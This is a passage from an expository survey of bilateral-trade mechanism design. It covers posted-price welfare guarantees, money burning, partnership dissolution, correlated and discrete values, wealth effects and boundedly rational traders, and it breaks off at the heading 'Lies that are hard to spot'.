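A welfare share also depends on where we set zero. Adding 10 to both traders' values leaves the bargaining problem unchanged, but never trading then achieves 98 percent of first-best welfare. The share of the gains from trade does not change, so it is the better measure of how well a mechanism handles private information.

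Still, it is sometimes possible to guarantee a fraction of first-best welfare even when no fraction of the gains from trade can be guaranteed. Blumrosen and Dobzinski show that setting the price at the seller's median value secures at least half of first-best welfare. Setting it at the buyer's median value guarantees no fixed fraction. For example, if the good is worth 1 to the seller, and the buyer values it at 1,000 with probability 49 percent and at 0.01 otherwise, the price is 0.01 and the seller always refuses it.

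They get a better guarantee by drawing a number q between 1/e and 1 with density 1/q, and posting the price that a fraction q of sellers would accept. Take a buyer with value b, and let y be the probability that the seller's value is below b. Efficient trade happens with probability y. Under the random price, trade happens with probability

∫ q·(1/q) dq = y − 1/e, with q running from 1/e to y,

or never, if y is below 1/e. Either way, the mechanism misses efficient trades with probability at most 1/e, and each missed trade loses at most b. First-best welfare is at least b, so the mechanism secures at least 1 − 1/e of it, or about 63 percent. The designer needs to know only the seller's distribution.

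When both distributions are known, the best posted price always secures at least 73.8 percent of first-best welfare. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the figure is 0.738024…, and Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai independently found the same number. Since lotteries over prices do no better, no mechanism that meets the three conditions at the start of this section can guarantee a larger share.

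In the hardest cases, the buyer almost always has an ordinary value, with a tiny chance of an enormous one, and the seller's values are spread over the ordinary range. A price low enough for a buyer with an ordinary value excludes many sellers, while at a price high enough for every seller, only the rare buyer with an enormous value will trade.

Lin and colleagues also calculate what the best price guarantees when we know how large the first-best gains are relative to the seller's average value. The welfare column below follows from their figures for gains.

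| First-best gains ÷ seller's average value | Guaranteed share of gains | Guaranteed share of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 64% | 74% |
| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 99% |

As the possible gains shrink, the welfare guarantee approaches 100 percent while the guarantee for gains falls towards zero, though very slowly.

To beat 0.738, a designer has to give up a dominant strategy for at least one trader or relax budget balance. Dobzinski and Shaulker let the buyer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, subject to a minimum price. The seller's dominant strategy is still to accept any offer above their value. The buyer needs to know the seller's distribution to choose the best offer, but only the designer needs to know the buyer's distribution, which is used to set the minimum.

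Without a minimum, buyers offer too little, and the mechanism guarantees only 1 − 1/e of first-best welfare. A minimum that is too high excludes buyers with lower values. Dobzinski and Shaulker prove that some minimum always guarantees at least 0.746 of first-best welfare. This is only slightly better than a posted price, and in the uniform example there is no improvement, since every minimum from 0 to 1/2 yields gains of 1/8. The advantage is larger when the designer knows only the seller's distribution, because a suitable minimum guarantees 0.71, compared with 1/2 for a non-random posted price.

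If neither trader needs a dominant strategy, the second best guarantees about 0.888, according to Babaioff and colleagues.

### Burning money

The designer can also relax exact balance to weak balance, which allows the mechanism to burn some of the traders' money. Under Bayesian incentives, this cannot make the traders better off, because the mechanism could return the money to them without changing any trades.

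With dominant strategies and no randomness, the answer is also no. Drexl and Kleiner prove that a posted price is then best for the traders, whatever the distributions. But no single posted price allows every worthwhile trade. For example, a seller with value 0.05 and a buyer with value 0.45 won't trade at a price above 0.45, while a seller with value 0.55 and a buyer with value 0.95 won't trade at a price below 0.55.

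If a deterministic mechanism allowed trade when the seller's value is 0.05 and the buyer's is 0.45, and also when the seller's is 0.55 and the buyer's is 0.95, it would have to allow trade when the seller's is 0.05 and the buyer's is 0.95, since both are then at least as keen to trade. In that last case, the buyer could get the good by claiming 0.45, so they pay at most 0.45. The seller could sell by claiming 0.55, so they receive at least 0.55. The mechanism would therefore run a deficit of at least 0.1.

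Any two pairs that trade must therefore have an acceptable price in common. If every two of these price intervals overlap, they all share a point, so a single posted price allows every trade the mechanism allows.

Babaioff and colleagues show that randomness removes this obstacle. The mechanism can allow each of the two separate trades with probability 0.9 and always allow the trade between the two keenest types. It rounds the seller's report up to 0.05 or 0.55 and the buyer's down to 0.95 or 0.45, and refuses trade if a report lies beyond these limits. When the two keenest types meet, the buyer pays 0.45 for the first 0.9 of the probability and 0.95 for the last 0.1, which totals 0.5. The seller receives 0.55 for the first 0.9 and 0.05 for the last 0.1, which also totals 0.5. The surplus on the last 0.1 covers the deficit that remains on the first 0.9.

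| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Probability of trade | Buyer pays on average | Seller receives on average | Money burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under any lottery over posted prices, the probabilities of the two separate trades add up to at most 1, because no price allows both. Under this mechanism they add up to 1.8. The traders don't benefit yet, because the mechanism burns all the gain from both trades and a posted price of 0.5 would serve the two keenest types equally well.

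The benefit comes from extending the pattern to a long chain of separate pairs. When the seller from one pair meets the buyer from the next, they are like the two keenest types above and together keep more than half of the gain from their trade. A posted price can serve at most three of these wider pairs. If there are many such pairs and each contributes equally to the first-best gains, a posted price captures a tiny share of those gains, while the money-burning mechanism captures more than half. Babaioff and colleagues construct independent distributions with this property and prove that the advantage has no upper limit, even for each trader separately.

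Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, had already found a mechanism that beats every posted price. Their example used correlated values, and Babaioff and colleagues report that they thought the correlation was crucial. The new result shows that it isn't. With independent values, the welfare improvement cannot exceed a factor of 1.355, because the best posted price already secures 0.738 of the first best.

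Even with money burning, no mechanism can guarantee a fixed share of the first-best gains. Babaioff and colleagues construct distributions in which almost all of these gains come from many small trades, spread over the whole range of values. To secure a fixed share, a mechanism would have to allow these trades with substantial probability. As in the two-pair example, avoiding a deficit would then require a higher probability of trade between types keener to trade, and the required probability would keep rising with keenness until, after enough steps, it exceeded 1. The result holds even if we count the burned money as part of the gains.

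## When both sides own part of the good

In every sale so far, one trader owned the whole good. But business partners, divorcing couples and heirs to a farm each own a share of something only one of them can sensibly keep. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, asked when such owners can pass the whole asset to whoever values it most, with voluntary participation and no outside money. They found that this is often possible if no partner's share is too large.

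### Why part-owners need smaller rents

Suppose two partners own shares r and 1 − r of an asset. If the partner with share r values the whole asset at v, they can refuse to take part and keep a share worth rv to them. Efficiency requires the partner who values the asset more to buy the other out, so neither knows in advance whether they will buy or sell.

A part-owner who doesn't know whether they will buy or sell has less incentive to lie about their value. Sellers gain by overstating their value and buyers by understating it, but a part-owner has to send one report that serves for both roles. Overstating gets them a better price if they sell but a worse one if they buy.

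If both values are uniform on [0,1], a partner with value v gets the whole asset with probability v. By the envelope formula, their expected payoff rises with v at the rate v, while the worth of their original share rises at the rate r. The net gain from taking part therefore falls until v reaches r and rises afterwards, so the worst-off type is v = r. This partner's expected final share equals their original share. Cramton and colleagues explain that such a partner has no reason to overstate or understate their value and so needs no rent.

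A partner with share r and any other value v needs a rent of (v − r)²/2, which averages (1 − 3r + 3r²)/6 over all values. The other partner's worst-off type is 1 − r, and their average rent is the same. Together, the rents come to

(1 − 3r + 3r²)/3.

The expected gains from trade are 1/6 for every division, as under sole ownership, because each partner values the asset at 1/2 on average. Efficient dissolution is possible exactly when the gains are at least as large as the rents, which simplifies to r(1 − r) ≥ 1/6. This holds when the larger share is at most (3 + √3)/6, or about 0.79.

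| Larger share | Total rents | Gains from trade | Gains minus rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.7 | 0.123 | 0.167 | 0.043 |
| 0.789 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.167 | −0.077 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | −0.167 |

The last row is the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, with worst-off types at the two extremes and a shortfall of 1/6.

The 0.79 figure applies only to two partners with uniformly distributed values. For any number of partners whose values come from the same distribution, Cramton and colleagues prove that efficient dissolution is always possible when the partners hold equal shares and never possible when one of them owns everything. In the uniform case, the largest share that still permits efficiency rises to 0.82 with 20 partners and 0.88 with 200.

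When one partner owns too much, some efficient trades must fail, but fewer than under sole ownership. Loertscher and Marx work out the second-best rule for a 90–10 partnership with uniform values. It is fully efficient when both values are low or both are high. In between, the minority partner gets the asset only if their value exceeds the majority owner's by some margin, which is smaller than the 1/4 that applies under sole ownership.

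### Ways to dissolve a partnership

Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that efficiently dissolves any partnership that can be dissolved efficiently. The highest bidder gets the asset, and each partner pays their own bid minus the average of the others' bids. With two partners and uniform values, a partner with value v bids v²/2 in equilibrium. A winner with value v therefore pays (v² − w²)/2 to a loser with value w, as in the expected-externality mechanism for a good that nobody owns.

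These payments don't depend on the original shares, so a large shareholder needs compensation before the bidding starts. In this example, the partner with the larger share r receives (2r − 1)/4. Suppose Ana owns 70 percent of a boat and values the whole boat at 0.3, while Ben owns 30 percent and values it at 0.8. Ben first pays Ana 0.1. He then bids 0.32 against her 0.045, wins, and pays her the difference, 0.275. In total, Ben pays Ana 0.375 for her share, which is worth 0.21 to her and 0.56 to him.

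The side payments depend on the distribution of values, which an arbitrator may not know. A simpler auction avoids this problem by having the higher bidder take the asset and pay the other partner half the average of the two bids. This works for two equal partners whatever the common distribution, but it treats everyone as an equal owner, so large shareholders may refuse to take part. When values are uniformly distributed, it fails once either partner owns more than 57.7 percent. With 20 partners, the limit is 5.54 percent, compared with an equal share of 5 percent.

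Many real partnership agreements instead contain a buy-out clause, sometimes called a Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at it. Cramton and colleagues object that the first partner will not name their true value. With equal shares and values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, a first partner with value 0.8 does best to name 0.65. If the second partner's value is 0.7, the second partner buys, although the first values the asset more. But such mistakes happen only when the two values are close, and they lose just one sixteenth of the possible gains on average. For two roughly equal partners, this simple clause may well be good enough.

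Awarding a licence by lottery and relying on resale is less efficient than having the applicants agree before the draw. Cramton and colleagues began their work because the US Federal Communications Commission planned to award mobile-telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owns a share of 1/n, so they could agree to give the licence to whoever values it most. After the draw, one applicant owns the whole licence, and with two applicants and uniformly distributed values, resale recovers at most 84 percent of the possible gains from trade.

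### Which property rights permit efficiency

Equal shares work because the partners' values come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that Ana's value is uniform on [0,1] and Ben's is uniform on [0.5,1.5]. By the same calculation, the gains minus the rents are r/2 − r² − 1/48 when Ana's share r is at most one half. Efficient dissolution is then possible only if she owns between about 5 and 45 percent. Equal partners would need a subsidy of 1/48, because Ben should usually end up with the asset and buying Ana's half is too expensive.

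*A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) gives a general rule for choosing shares. Efficient bargaining is possible if the starting point is the expected efficient decision. For a single asset, this means giving each person a share equal to the probability that they will value it most. In the example, Ana's share is 1/8 and Ben's is 7/8, well inside the feasible range.

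Suppose values are private and independent, and an efficient mechanism balances the budget exactly, with lump sums added so that each person's payment averages zero. Ana could ignore her true value and report one drawn at random from her own distribution. She would then get the asset one time in eight and pay nothing on average, which she values as much as her original share. An honest report must be at least as good as this random one, so she is willing to take part whatever her value.

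The rule requires the total surplus to be convex in the decision, which means that a certain amount is worth no more than a gamble with the same average. A fixed share of an asset meets this condition when half the asset is worth exactly half as much as the whole. If the first half is worth more than the second, people may prefer to keep what they have.

In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (2016), Segal and Whinston study the opposite case. For ordinary ownership, they show that efficient bargaining is impossible if two conditions hold:

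- each person might turn out to be a type who can stay out of the bargaining without any loss of efficiency, whatever the others' values;
- there is usually more than one way to divide the gains that no group of participants could improve on by themselves.

A buyer with value 0 and a sole owner with value 1 are types of the first kind in the uniform example. A part-owner has no such type, since efficiency always requires someone to buy the other out. (Property rights matter in a similar way for public goods, where Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, identifies rights that allow efficient voluntary agreements.)

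When an asset cannot have several owners, the law can still give one person an option to take it at a fixed price, as when a polluter may pollute but must pay damages. Suppose the owner's and the option holder's values are both uniform on [0,1]. At an option price of 1/2, efficient bargaining needs a subsidy of 1/24, compared with 1/6 under outright ownership. Segal and Whinston find that 1/2 is the best price here. They also find that, with no subsidy available, an option price close to 0 or 1 leads to worse results than giving one person full ownership, whatever the distributions.

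Unequal bargaining power can also undo the benefits of shared ownership. Loertscher and Marx show that if two partners' ranges of values overlap, full efficiency requires equal bargaining weights, no matter how the partners divide the asset.

### When one partner's information matters to the other

Partners in a business often know different things about its value, so each would revise their own valuation if they learned what the other knew. *Partnerships, lemons and efficient trade* (Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 1999) shows that, compared with the case of private values, efficient trade is harder if good news for one partner is also good news for the other, and easier if it is bad news for the other.

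Suppose each partner receives an independent signal, uniform on [0,1], and values the asset at their own signal plus c times the other's, with c below 1. A positive c narrows the gap between their values, so the expected gains fall from 1/6 to (1 − c)/6. The rents don't change, because each partner can still lie only about their own signal. Efficient dissolution now requires r(1 − r) ≥ (1 + c)/6.

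| Effect of the other's signal, c | Largest share that permits efficiency |
|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 1/4 | 0.70 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Above 1/2 | None |

Segal and Whinston's argument also fails here when c is positive. A partner who sends a random report still gets the asset half the time, but mostly when the other partner's signal is low and the asset is worth less.

Equal initial shares are not always best. Jehiel and Pauzner (2006), in *Partnership dissolution with interdependent values*, study partnerships in which only one side knows what the asset is worth to each of them. They find that full efficiency is impossible in many cases, and that the subsidy needed to restore it is then smallest when one side owns everything at the start. Moldovanu's (2002) survey, *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, concludes that unequal shares are the main obstacle when values are private, but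 that unequal information is a major one when values are interdependent.

### Two people and two assets

Two people may also each own a whole asset, such as neighbouring plots of land or related patents. Figueroa and Vasiliki Skreta let each person have separate private values for asset A, asset B and the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

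| | One person owns both | Each person owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Never efficient | Efficient for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Efficient for some distributions | Never efficient |

When one person owns two complements, efficiency requires the pair to stay together. The two assets are then effectively a single good with a sole owner, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

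When two people each own one of two complementary assets, combining the assets can create enough value to compensate both owners. Suppose either asset alone is worth at most 1 to anyone, while the pair is always worth more than 2. The owners can hold a second-price auction between themselves for the pair. If the pair is worth 2.3 to one owner and 2.6 to the other, the second owner wins and pays 2.3. This is enough to pay each owner 1, the most their own asset could have been worth to them, and leave 0.3.

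When two substitute assets have one owner each, no distribution of values permits efficiency, even though the arrangement may resemble an equal partnership. An owner may value their own asset at the maximum and the other at nothing, so the worst-off types are back at the extremes and the rents are large again. In a partnership, or when the assets are identical, one number determines both what an owner would accept for their own holding and what they would pay for the other's, which is why dispersed ownership can still be efficient.

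Efficiency when one person owns both substitutes is the most surprising entry in the table and the most fragile. In Figueroa and Skreta's example, asset B alone is worth about 0.9 to the owner, but the pair is worth at most 0.1. Refusing to trade leaves the owner with the pair, so it takes little to persuade them to take part. The result holds only if an asset is costly to keep and the owner cannot freely discard it, as with a licence that carries heavy obligations.

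### Can anyone choose the shares?

One objection is that ownership is usually settled long before anyone thinks about trading. A person who inherits a house owns all of it, even if a half share would have made bargaining easier. Selling half of the house first and then dissolving the resulting partnership does not avoid the problem, because the two steps together form a mechanism that starts with a sole owner, and the theorem applies to that mechanism.

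Contracts and laws often set shares before people learn how much they value the good. Founders choose how to divide a new company, legislators write the rules for divorce and inheritance, and regulators decide who gets a new licence and on what terms. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the advantage of nearly equal shares may influence how people form partnerships.

People who can choose their shares in advance could also sign a binding contract to trade efficiently later. If one person owns the whole good, that contract needs penalties for withdrawing. Equal partners don't need penalties, because each partner still expects to gain from taking part after learning their own value, whatever that value is. Shared ownership is therefore most useful where courts would struggle to enforce a contract against someone who wants to withdraw.

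Shares that make later bargaining easy may have other drawbacks. Segal and Whinston note that economists have mostly judged property rights by their effect on investment, and a different division may be best for that purpose. Transferring an asset can also be expensive. Salant and Siegel (2012) study this problem in *Reallocation Costs and Efficiency*, where two people divide an asset before they know its value to them. Equal partners must always transfer half of the asset to reach the efficient outcome, while a sole owner with the same distribution of values as the buyer should keep it half the time.

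## Correlated values, discrete values and other changed assumptions

Most sellers own the whole of what they sell. When a sole owner faces a single buyer, trade can be efficient without a subsidy only if one of the theorem's other assumptions fails. Those assumptions concern which values are possible, what can be inferred about one trader's value from the other's, how much money matters to the traders, and how they reason.

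### Gaps between possible values

The theorem assumes that every value within each trader's range is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite show why this matters with an example in which the seller values the good at 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trade is beneficial only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and both then accept a posted price of 2. The posted price is therefore efficient, even though the ranges [1,4] and [0,3] overlap.

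Groves payments would do worse here because the buyer would pay 1 and the seller would receive 3, so the mediator would lose 2 on every trade. But no buyer has a value between 0 and 3, so the mediator can raise the buyer's price from 1 to anything up to 3 without turning anyone away or giving anyone a reason to lie.

Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, work out the extent of this effect for any number of agents. When an agent's possible types fall into separate groups, the free term in a Groves payment can also depend on which decision is efficient, within limits that preserve the agent's incentive to report truthfully. In their example, an auctioneer knows that a bidder wants exactly one of two items and values it at $4 or more, but doesn't know which item. The pivot mechanism charges this bidder $1 and the best Groves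 mechanism charges $2, but the auctioneer can charge $4 for whichever item the bidder wins. Their results are about revenue in general, but they are relevant to bilateral trade because an efficient mechanism there needs extra revenue to balance its budget.

With finitely many values, when a trade occurs, the mediator can charge the buyer the lowest possible buyer value above s and needs to pay the seller only the highest possible seller value below b. Efficient trade is possible exactly when the mediator doesn't lose money on average with these payments. Matsuo (1989), in *On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms*, and later Kos and Manea, studied when the impossibility fails in such cases. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2016), in *Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values*, give a necessary and sufficient condition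 for any trade rule, analogous to the budget inequality.

Suppose each trader's value is equally likely to be any of n evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The mediator's best average budget is then (5 − n)/(6n).

| Number of possible values | Expected gains from trade | Mediator's best budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.194 | −0.028 |
| 10 | 0.183 | −0.083 |
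| 100 | 0.168 | −0.158 |
| Continuum | 0.167 | −0.167 |

Efficient trade is possible with up to five values and impossible with six or more. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013), in *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*, likewise find that efficiency requires a small number of values, and that the limit depends on how likely each value is. *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* reports a computer search of discrete cases. The impossibility seemed to hold generally when there were many possible values, but surprisingly often it did not hold in cases with a realistic structure.

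Someone selling a house could value it at any of thousands of dollar amounts, so rounding to whole dollars leaves only small gaps between the possible values. Large gaps are more plausible when a value depends on a single event, such as whether a firm has won a contract for which it needs the seller's machine.

Even then, exact efficiency is fragile. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, adding a tiny chance that each trader's value lies anywhere in their range raises the minimum subsidy from zero to about 1/2, which is the entire expected gain from trade. Efficiency now requires that even a rare buyer with a value just above 1 can buy from a seller with value 1. A buyer with value 3 can pose as this rare buyer, so the mediator can charge the buyer with value 3 no more than about 1. But the posted price of 2 still secures almost all the gains, since it fails only when a rare value occurs.

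### Values that reveal something about each other

If the traders' values are correlated, each trader's own value is a clue to the other's. A mediator can use this to catch lies.

In Myerson's example, a seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 100 is keen to trade, and a seller with value 80 or a buyer with value 20 is reluctant. Suppose both traders are keen with probability 0.3, both are reluctant with probability 0.3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.2. Each trader then believes there is a 0.6 probability that the other is of the same kind, keen or reluctant. The payments just described for discrete values would leave the mediator with an average deficit of 10.

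The mediator can remove a keen buyer's information rent with a side bet on the seller's report. A buyer who claims to be reluctant receives 96 if the seller also claims to be reluctant, and pays 144 if the seller claims to be keen.

- For a buyer who really is reluctant, the bet is fair, because 0.6 × 96 = 0.4 × 144.
- A keen buyer who takes the bet expects to lose 0.6 × 144 − 0.4 × 96 = 48. Posing as reluctant saves them 80 on the price whenever the seller is keen, which is also worth 48 on average.

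The mediator can therefore charge buyers the good's full value to them, and buyers who value it highly still gain nothing by lying. A similar bet for the seller lets the mediator pay only what the good is worth to the seller, without giving sellers who value it less a reason to lie.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Probability | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Mediator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
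| 0 | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 164 | 0 | 164 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | −64 | 164 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.3 | −96 | 96 | −192 |

The mediator keeps 38 on average, which is the whole expected gain from trade. It can return this money by paying each trader 19 for taking part. Every efficient trade then happens, both traders expect to gain, and the budget balances on average.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean introduced mechanisms of this kind in the 1980s. Kosenok and Severinov explain that the bets work if no type's beliefs about the other agents are a weighted average of the beliefs of that agent's other types. In *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, McAfee and Reny (1992) studied how far such bets can reduce rents in a large class of problems. They argued that the distortions usually attributed to private information result from assuming independence. They also proved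 that bargaining between two people can be efficient if one trader's value shifts the likely values of the other in certain ways.

In the example, the mediator takes the other side of each bet, winning 164 in some cases and losing 192 in another. Without a mediator who can do this, the traders have to bet against each other, which gives them a new reason to lie. A reluctant seller who took the other side of the buyer's bet would expect to lose 57.6 on it by being honest and to win 86.4 by claiming to be keen.

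No other exactly balanced scheme works in this example either. Let the buyer pay the seller a when their values are 20 and 0, and d when their values are 100 and 80. Adding the participation conditions of the two reluctant types cancels any payment between them when they don't trade, and shows that d must exceed a by at least 60. Adding the honesty conditions of the two keen types shows that d can exceed a by at most 100 times the probability that a keen trader meets a reluctant one. That probability is 0.4, so d can exceed a by at most 40, and the conditions conflict. If the probability were 0.6 or more, every efficient trade could be secured without side bets, by setting a price of 20 when only the seller is keen, 50 when both are, and 80 when only the buyer is. Side bets between the two traders can therefore secure every efficient trade here only when ordinary prices could too.

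Kosenok and Severinov identify the general condition for exact balance, which they call identifiability. If someone lies and the pattern of reports no longer matches the true distribution, there must be an agent who could not have caused the mismatch by lying. The mechanism can then safely pay the liar's fine to that agent. Together with Crémer and McLean's condition, identifiability makes every efficient rule possible with voluntary participation and exact balance, whatever the agents' utilities. It almost always holds with three or more agents, as long as none has too many types, but it fails with two agents who have equally many types.

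In their example with two buyers and two sellers, efficient trade can be impossible when values are independent. It becomes possible if the probability that all four are keen rises by any amount and the probability that all four are reluctant falls by the same amount.

This is hard to believe as a description of real markets because the bets become very large when the correlation is weak. In the two-trader example, the fine is 144 when traders expect to meet their own kind with probability 0.6, about 1,040 when the probability is 0.51, and about 10,000 when it is 0.501. Smaller bets would be enough for efficiency, which doesn't require removing all the rents, but they also grow without limit as the correlation disappears.

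Few people could pay a fine of 10,000 over a good worth 20 to them, and a court might not enforce it. Traders who can walk away after hearing both reports would never pay it. Even traders who could afford the fine might refuse the bet, because people who dislike risk turn down fair bets.

The mediator also has to know the traders' beliefs almost exactly. If the mediator bases the bets on a probability of 0.51 but a reluctant buyer believes it is 0.50, this buyer expects to lose about 20 on the bet. That is more than the 18 or so they would receive for taking part, so they stay away. The method also requires traders with different values to have different beliefs. Kosenok and Severinov find this plausible for firms that compete for mineral rights, since a firm learns from a geological survey about both its own profits and its rivals' surveys. It is less plausible for the sale of a piano. If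 some keen buyers and some reluctant buyers have the same beliefs about the seller, the mediator cannot use a bet on the seller's report to tell them apart.

### Wealth and the value of money

The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not they have the good. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assume that the good is normal, meaning that people would pay more for it if they were richer.

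In their simplest example, a trader of type θ has utility (1 + θ)m with the good and m money, and utility m without the good. Suppose the seller starts with 100 and the buyer with 300. A lottery then gives one of them the good and all 400, with a probability equal to their share of the money. The seller wins a quarter of the time, so their expected utility is (1 + θ) × 100, the same as if they had kept the good. The buyer wins three quarters of the time, so their expected utility is (1 + θ) × 300, more than the 300 they started with. Neither trader can gain by lying about their type, because the lottery doesn't depend on what they report.

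The outcome is efficient because money is worth more to whoever has the good. If one trader has the good and the other holds some of the money, both could do better with a gamble that gives the good and the money to the same trader. This extra gain helps cover the information rents, and it doesn't exist when utility is linear.

Garratt and Pycia's main theorem covers a broad class of utilities. For every initial division of money except one, efficient trade is possible if the traders' private information has a small enough effect on their utilities, or if the ranges of possible types are narrow enough. The traders never risk more money than they own, so the objection to Crémer and McLean's bets doesn't apply. The theorem also covers utilities arbitrarily close to linear, which is another sign that the exact impossibility is fragile.

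However, "efficient" here means only that no other arrangement would make both traders better off. In the lottery above, the buyer gets the good three times in four even if the buyer's type is 0.1 and the seller's is 0.9. The lottery also requires the traders to gamble everything they have over one good. Wealth effects may matter when a family buys a house, but few families would settle the sale this way, and wealth effects hardly matter for smaller purchases such as a second-hand piano.

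### When the seller knows what the good is worth to the buyer

As with partnerships, efficient trade is usually harder when one side's information affects what the good is worth to the other.

Suppose only the seller knows the quality q of a used car, which is uniform on [0,1]. The car is worth q to the seller and 1.5q to the buyer, so they should always trade. At a price p, the seller will sell only if q is below p. The average quality of a car offered at that price is p/2, so the car is worth 0.75p to the buyer on average, and the buyer refuses every price. This is the "lemons" problem that George Akerlof described in 1970.

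Under any trade rule, the seller's average rent is exactly twice the gains from trade, so no mechanism can produce trade without a subsidy. If the buyer's value were known and did not depend on q, the buyer could offer their full value, and every efficient trade would take place despite the seller's private information.

The problem is worse when each person has private information that affects the other's value. In the earlier partnership example, each person's value was their own signal plus c times the other's. If one person owns the whole asset, efficient trade needs a subsidy of (1 + c)/6. As c rises from 0 to 1/2, the subsidy rises from 1/6 to 1/4, while the gains from trade fall from 1/6 to 1/12.

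According to Kosenok and Severinov, Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that when agents' information has several independent dimensions, efficient mechanisms exist only in exceptional cases. Suppose the seller knows two unrelated things, what the good is worth to them and what it is worth to the buyer. Two sellers who both value the good at 0.5 rank all possible deals the same way, even if one knows that the buyer would value it at 0.3 and the other knows that the buyer would value it at 0.8. Any payment that attracts one attracts the other, so a mechanism cannot rely on their reports to determine which of them should sell. Subsidies do not solve this problem, because they give the seller no reason to report the buyer's value truthfully.

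One remedy is to postpone the payment. Kunimoto and Zhang study efficient voluntary trade in two-stage mechanisms, which can use what the buyer learns from owning the good. For example, if a court could observe the used car's quality q after the sale, a price of 1.25q would make every trade worthwhile for both sides. If only the buyer can observe it, the payment has to depend on what the buyer reports.

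### Traders who assume the worst

So far, each trader has known the distribution of the other's value and maximized their average gain. In *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, Wolitzky (2016) studies traders who know little beyond each other's average value and judge each option by the distribution that would be worst for them. He determines exactly when such traders can trade efficiently. He reports that a fairly simple double auction is enough whenever they can, and that sometimes an even simpler rule based on a reference price is too.

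A rule of this kind works if both average values are 1/2. The traders trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. The price is 1/2 if that lies between their reports, and otherwise it is the report closer to 1/2. For example, a seller with value 0.6 and a buyer with value 0.9 trade at 0.6.

This seller would gain by claiming 0.7 if values were uniformly distributed and the traders knew it. But a pessimistic seller considers it possible that every buyer values the good at exactly 1/2, in which case a seller who claims 0.7 never sells. Since the lie gains nothing in the worst case, the seller has no reason to tell it. Every efficient trade takes place, the budget balances exactly, and nobody loses.

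A truthful report of 0.6 also brings the seller no gain, so the seller has no positive reason to be honest either. A seller who gave any weight to more favourable distributions would exaggerate. This makes this way around the theorem less convincing, although traders can come close to efficiency with less extreme pessimism. Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, add only a small amount of such uncertainty to the standard model and construct a mechanism with almost efficient trade.

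### Traders who misjudge each other

In equilibrium, traders correctly predict each other's strategies. Level-k models replace this assumption with a fixed number of steps of reasoning. A level-1 trader best responds to someone who bids at random, a level-2 trader best responds to a level-1 trader, and so on. These models often describe how people behave in new situations.

In the uniform example of the split-the-difference auction, a level-1 buyer offers 2b/3 and a level-1 seller asks 2s/3 + 1/3. They trade only if b − s is at least 1/2, which realizes half of the first-best gains. Two level-2 traders each wrongly expect the other to bid cautiously, so both bid more generously. Their mistaken beliefs lead them to trade in most cases where b − s is at least 1/6 and to realize about 92 percent of the first-best gains, more than the 84 percent that any equilibrium can achieve.

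Whether a designer can exploit such mistakes depends on whether the mechanism must induce honest reports. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, points out that the revelation principle fails for level-k traders, so requiring honest reports restricts the designer. He shows that the impossibility still holds under this restriction, and that only posted prices remain if the designer cannot observe the traders' levels. Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, doesn't require honest reports and finds that efficient trade is always possible.

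Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, helps to explain the difference by studying mechanisms that must produce the same outcome, including the payment, however the traders reason. The auction above fails this requirement because a seller with value 0.3 and a buyer with value 0.6 trade if both are level-2 but not if both are level-1. If a mechanism meets the requirement, all traders in effect predict the outcome correctly, even if they are wrong about each other's strategies. They will then accept the mechanism only if it satisfies the ordinary Bayesian honesty conditions, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

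Rubbini proves this for a large class of theories about how people reason. The exceptions include models in which every trader is level-1, and "cursed" equilibrium, in which traders underestimate how much other traders' actions depend on what those traders know. If the outcome may vary with the traders' reasoning, the designer can offer each type a different incentive that the type believes will apply. Such a mechanism is a weak basis for a permanent market, because traders who meet often will notice that their predictions are wrong.

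### Lies that are hard to spot

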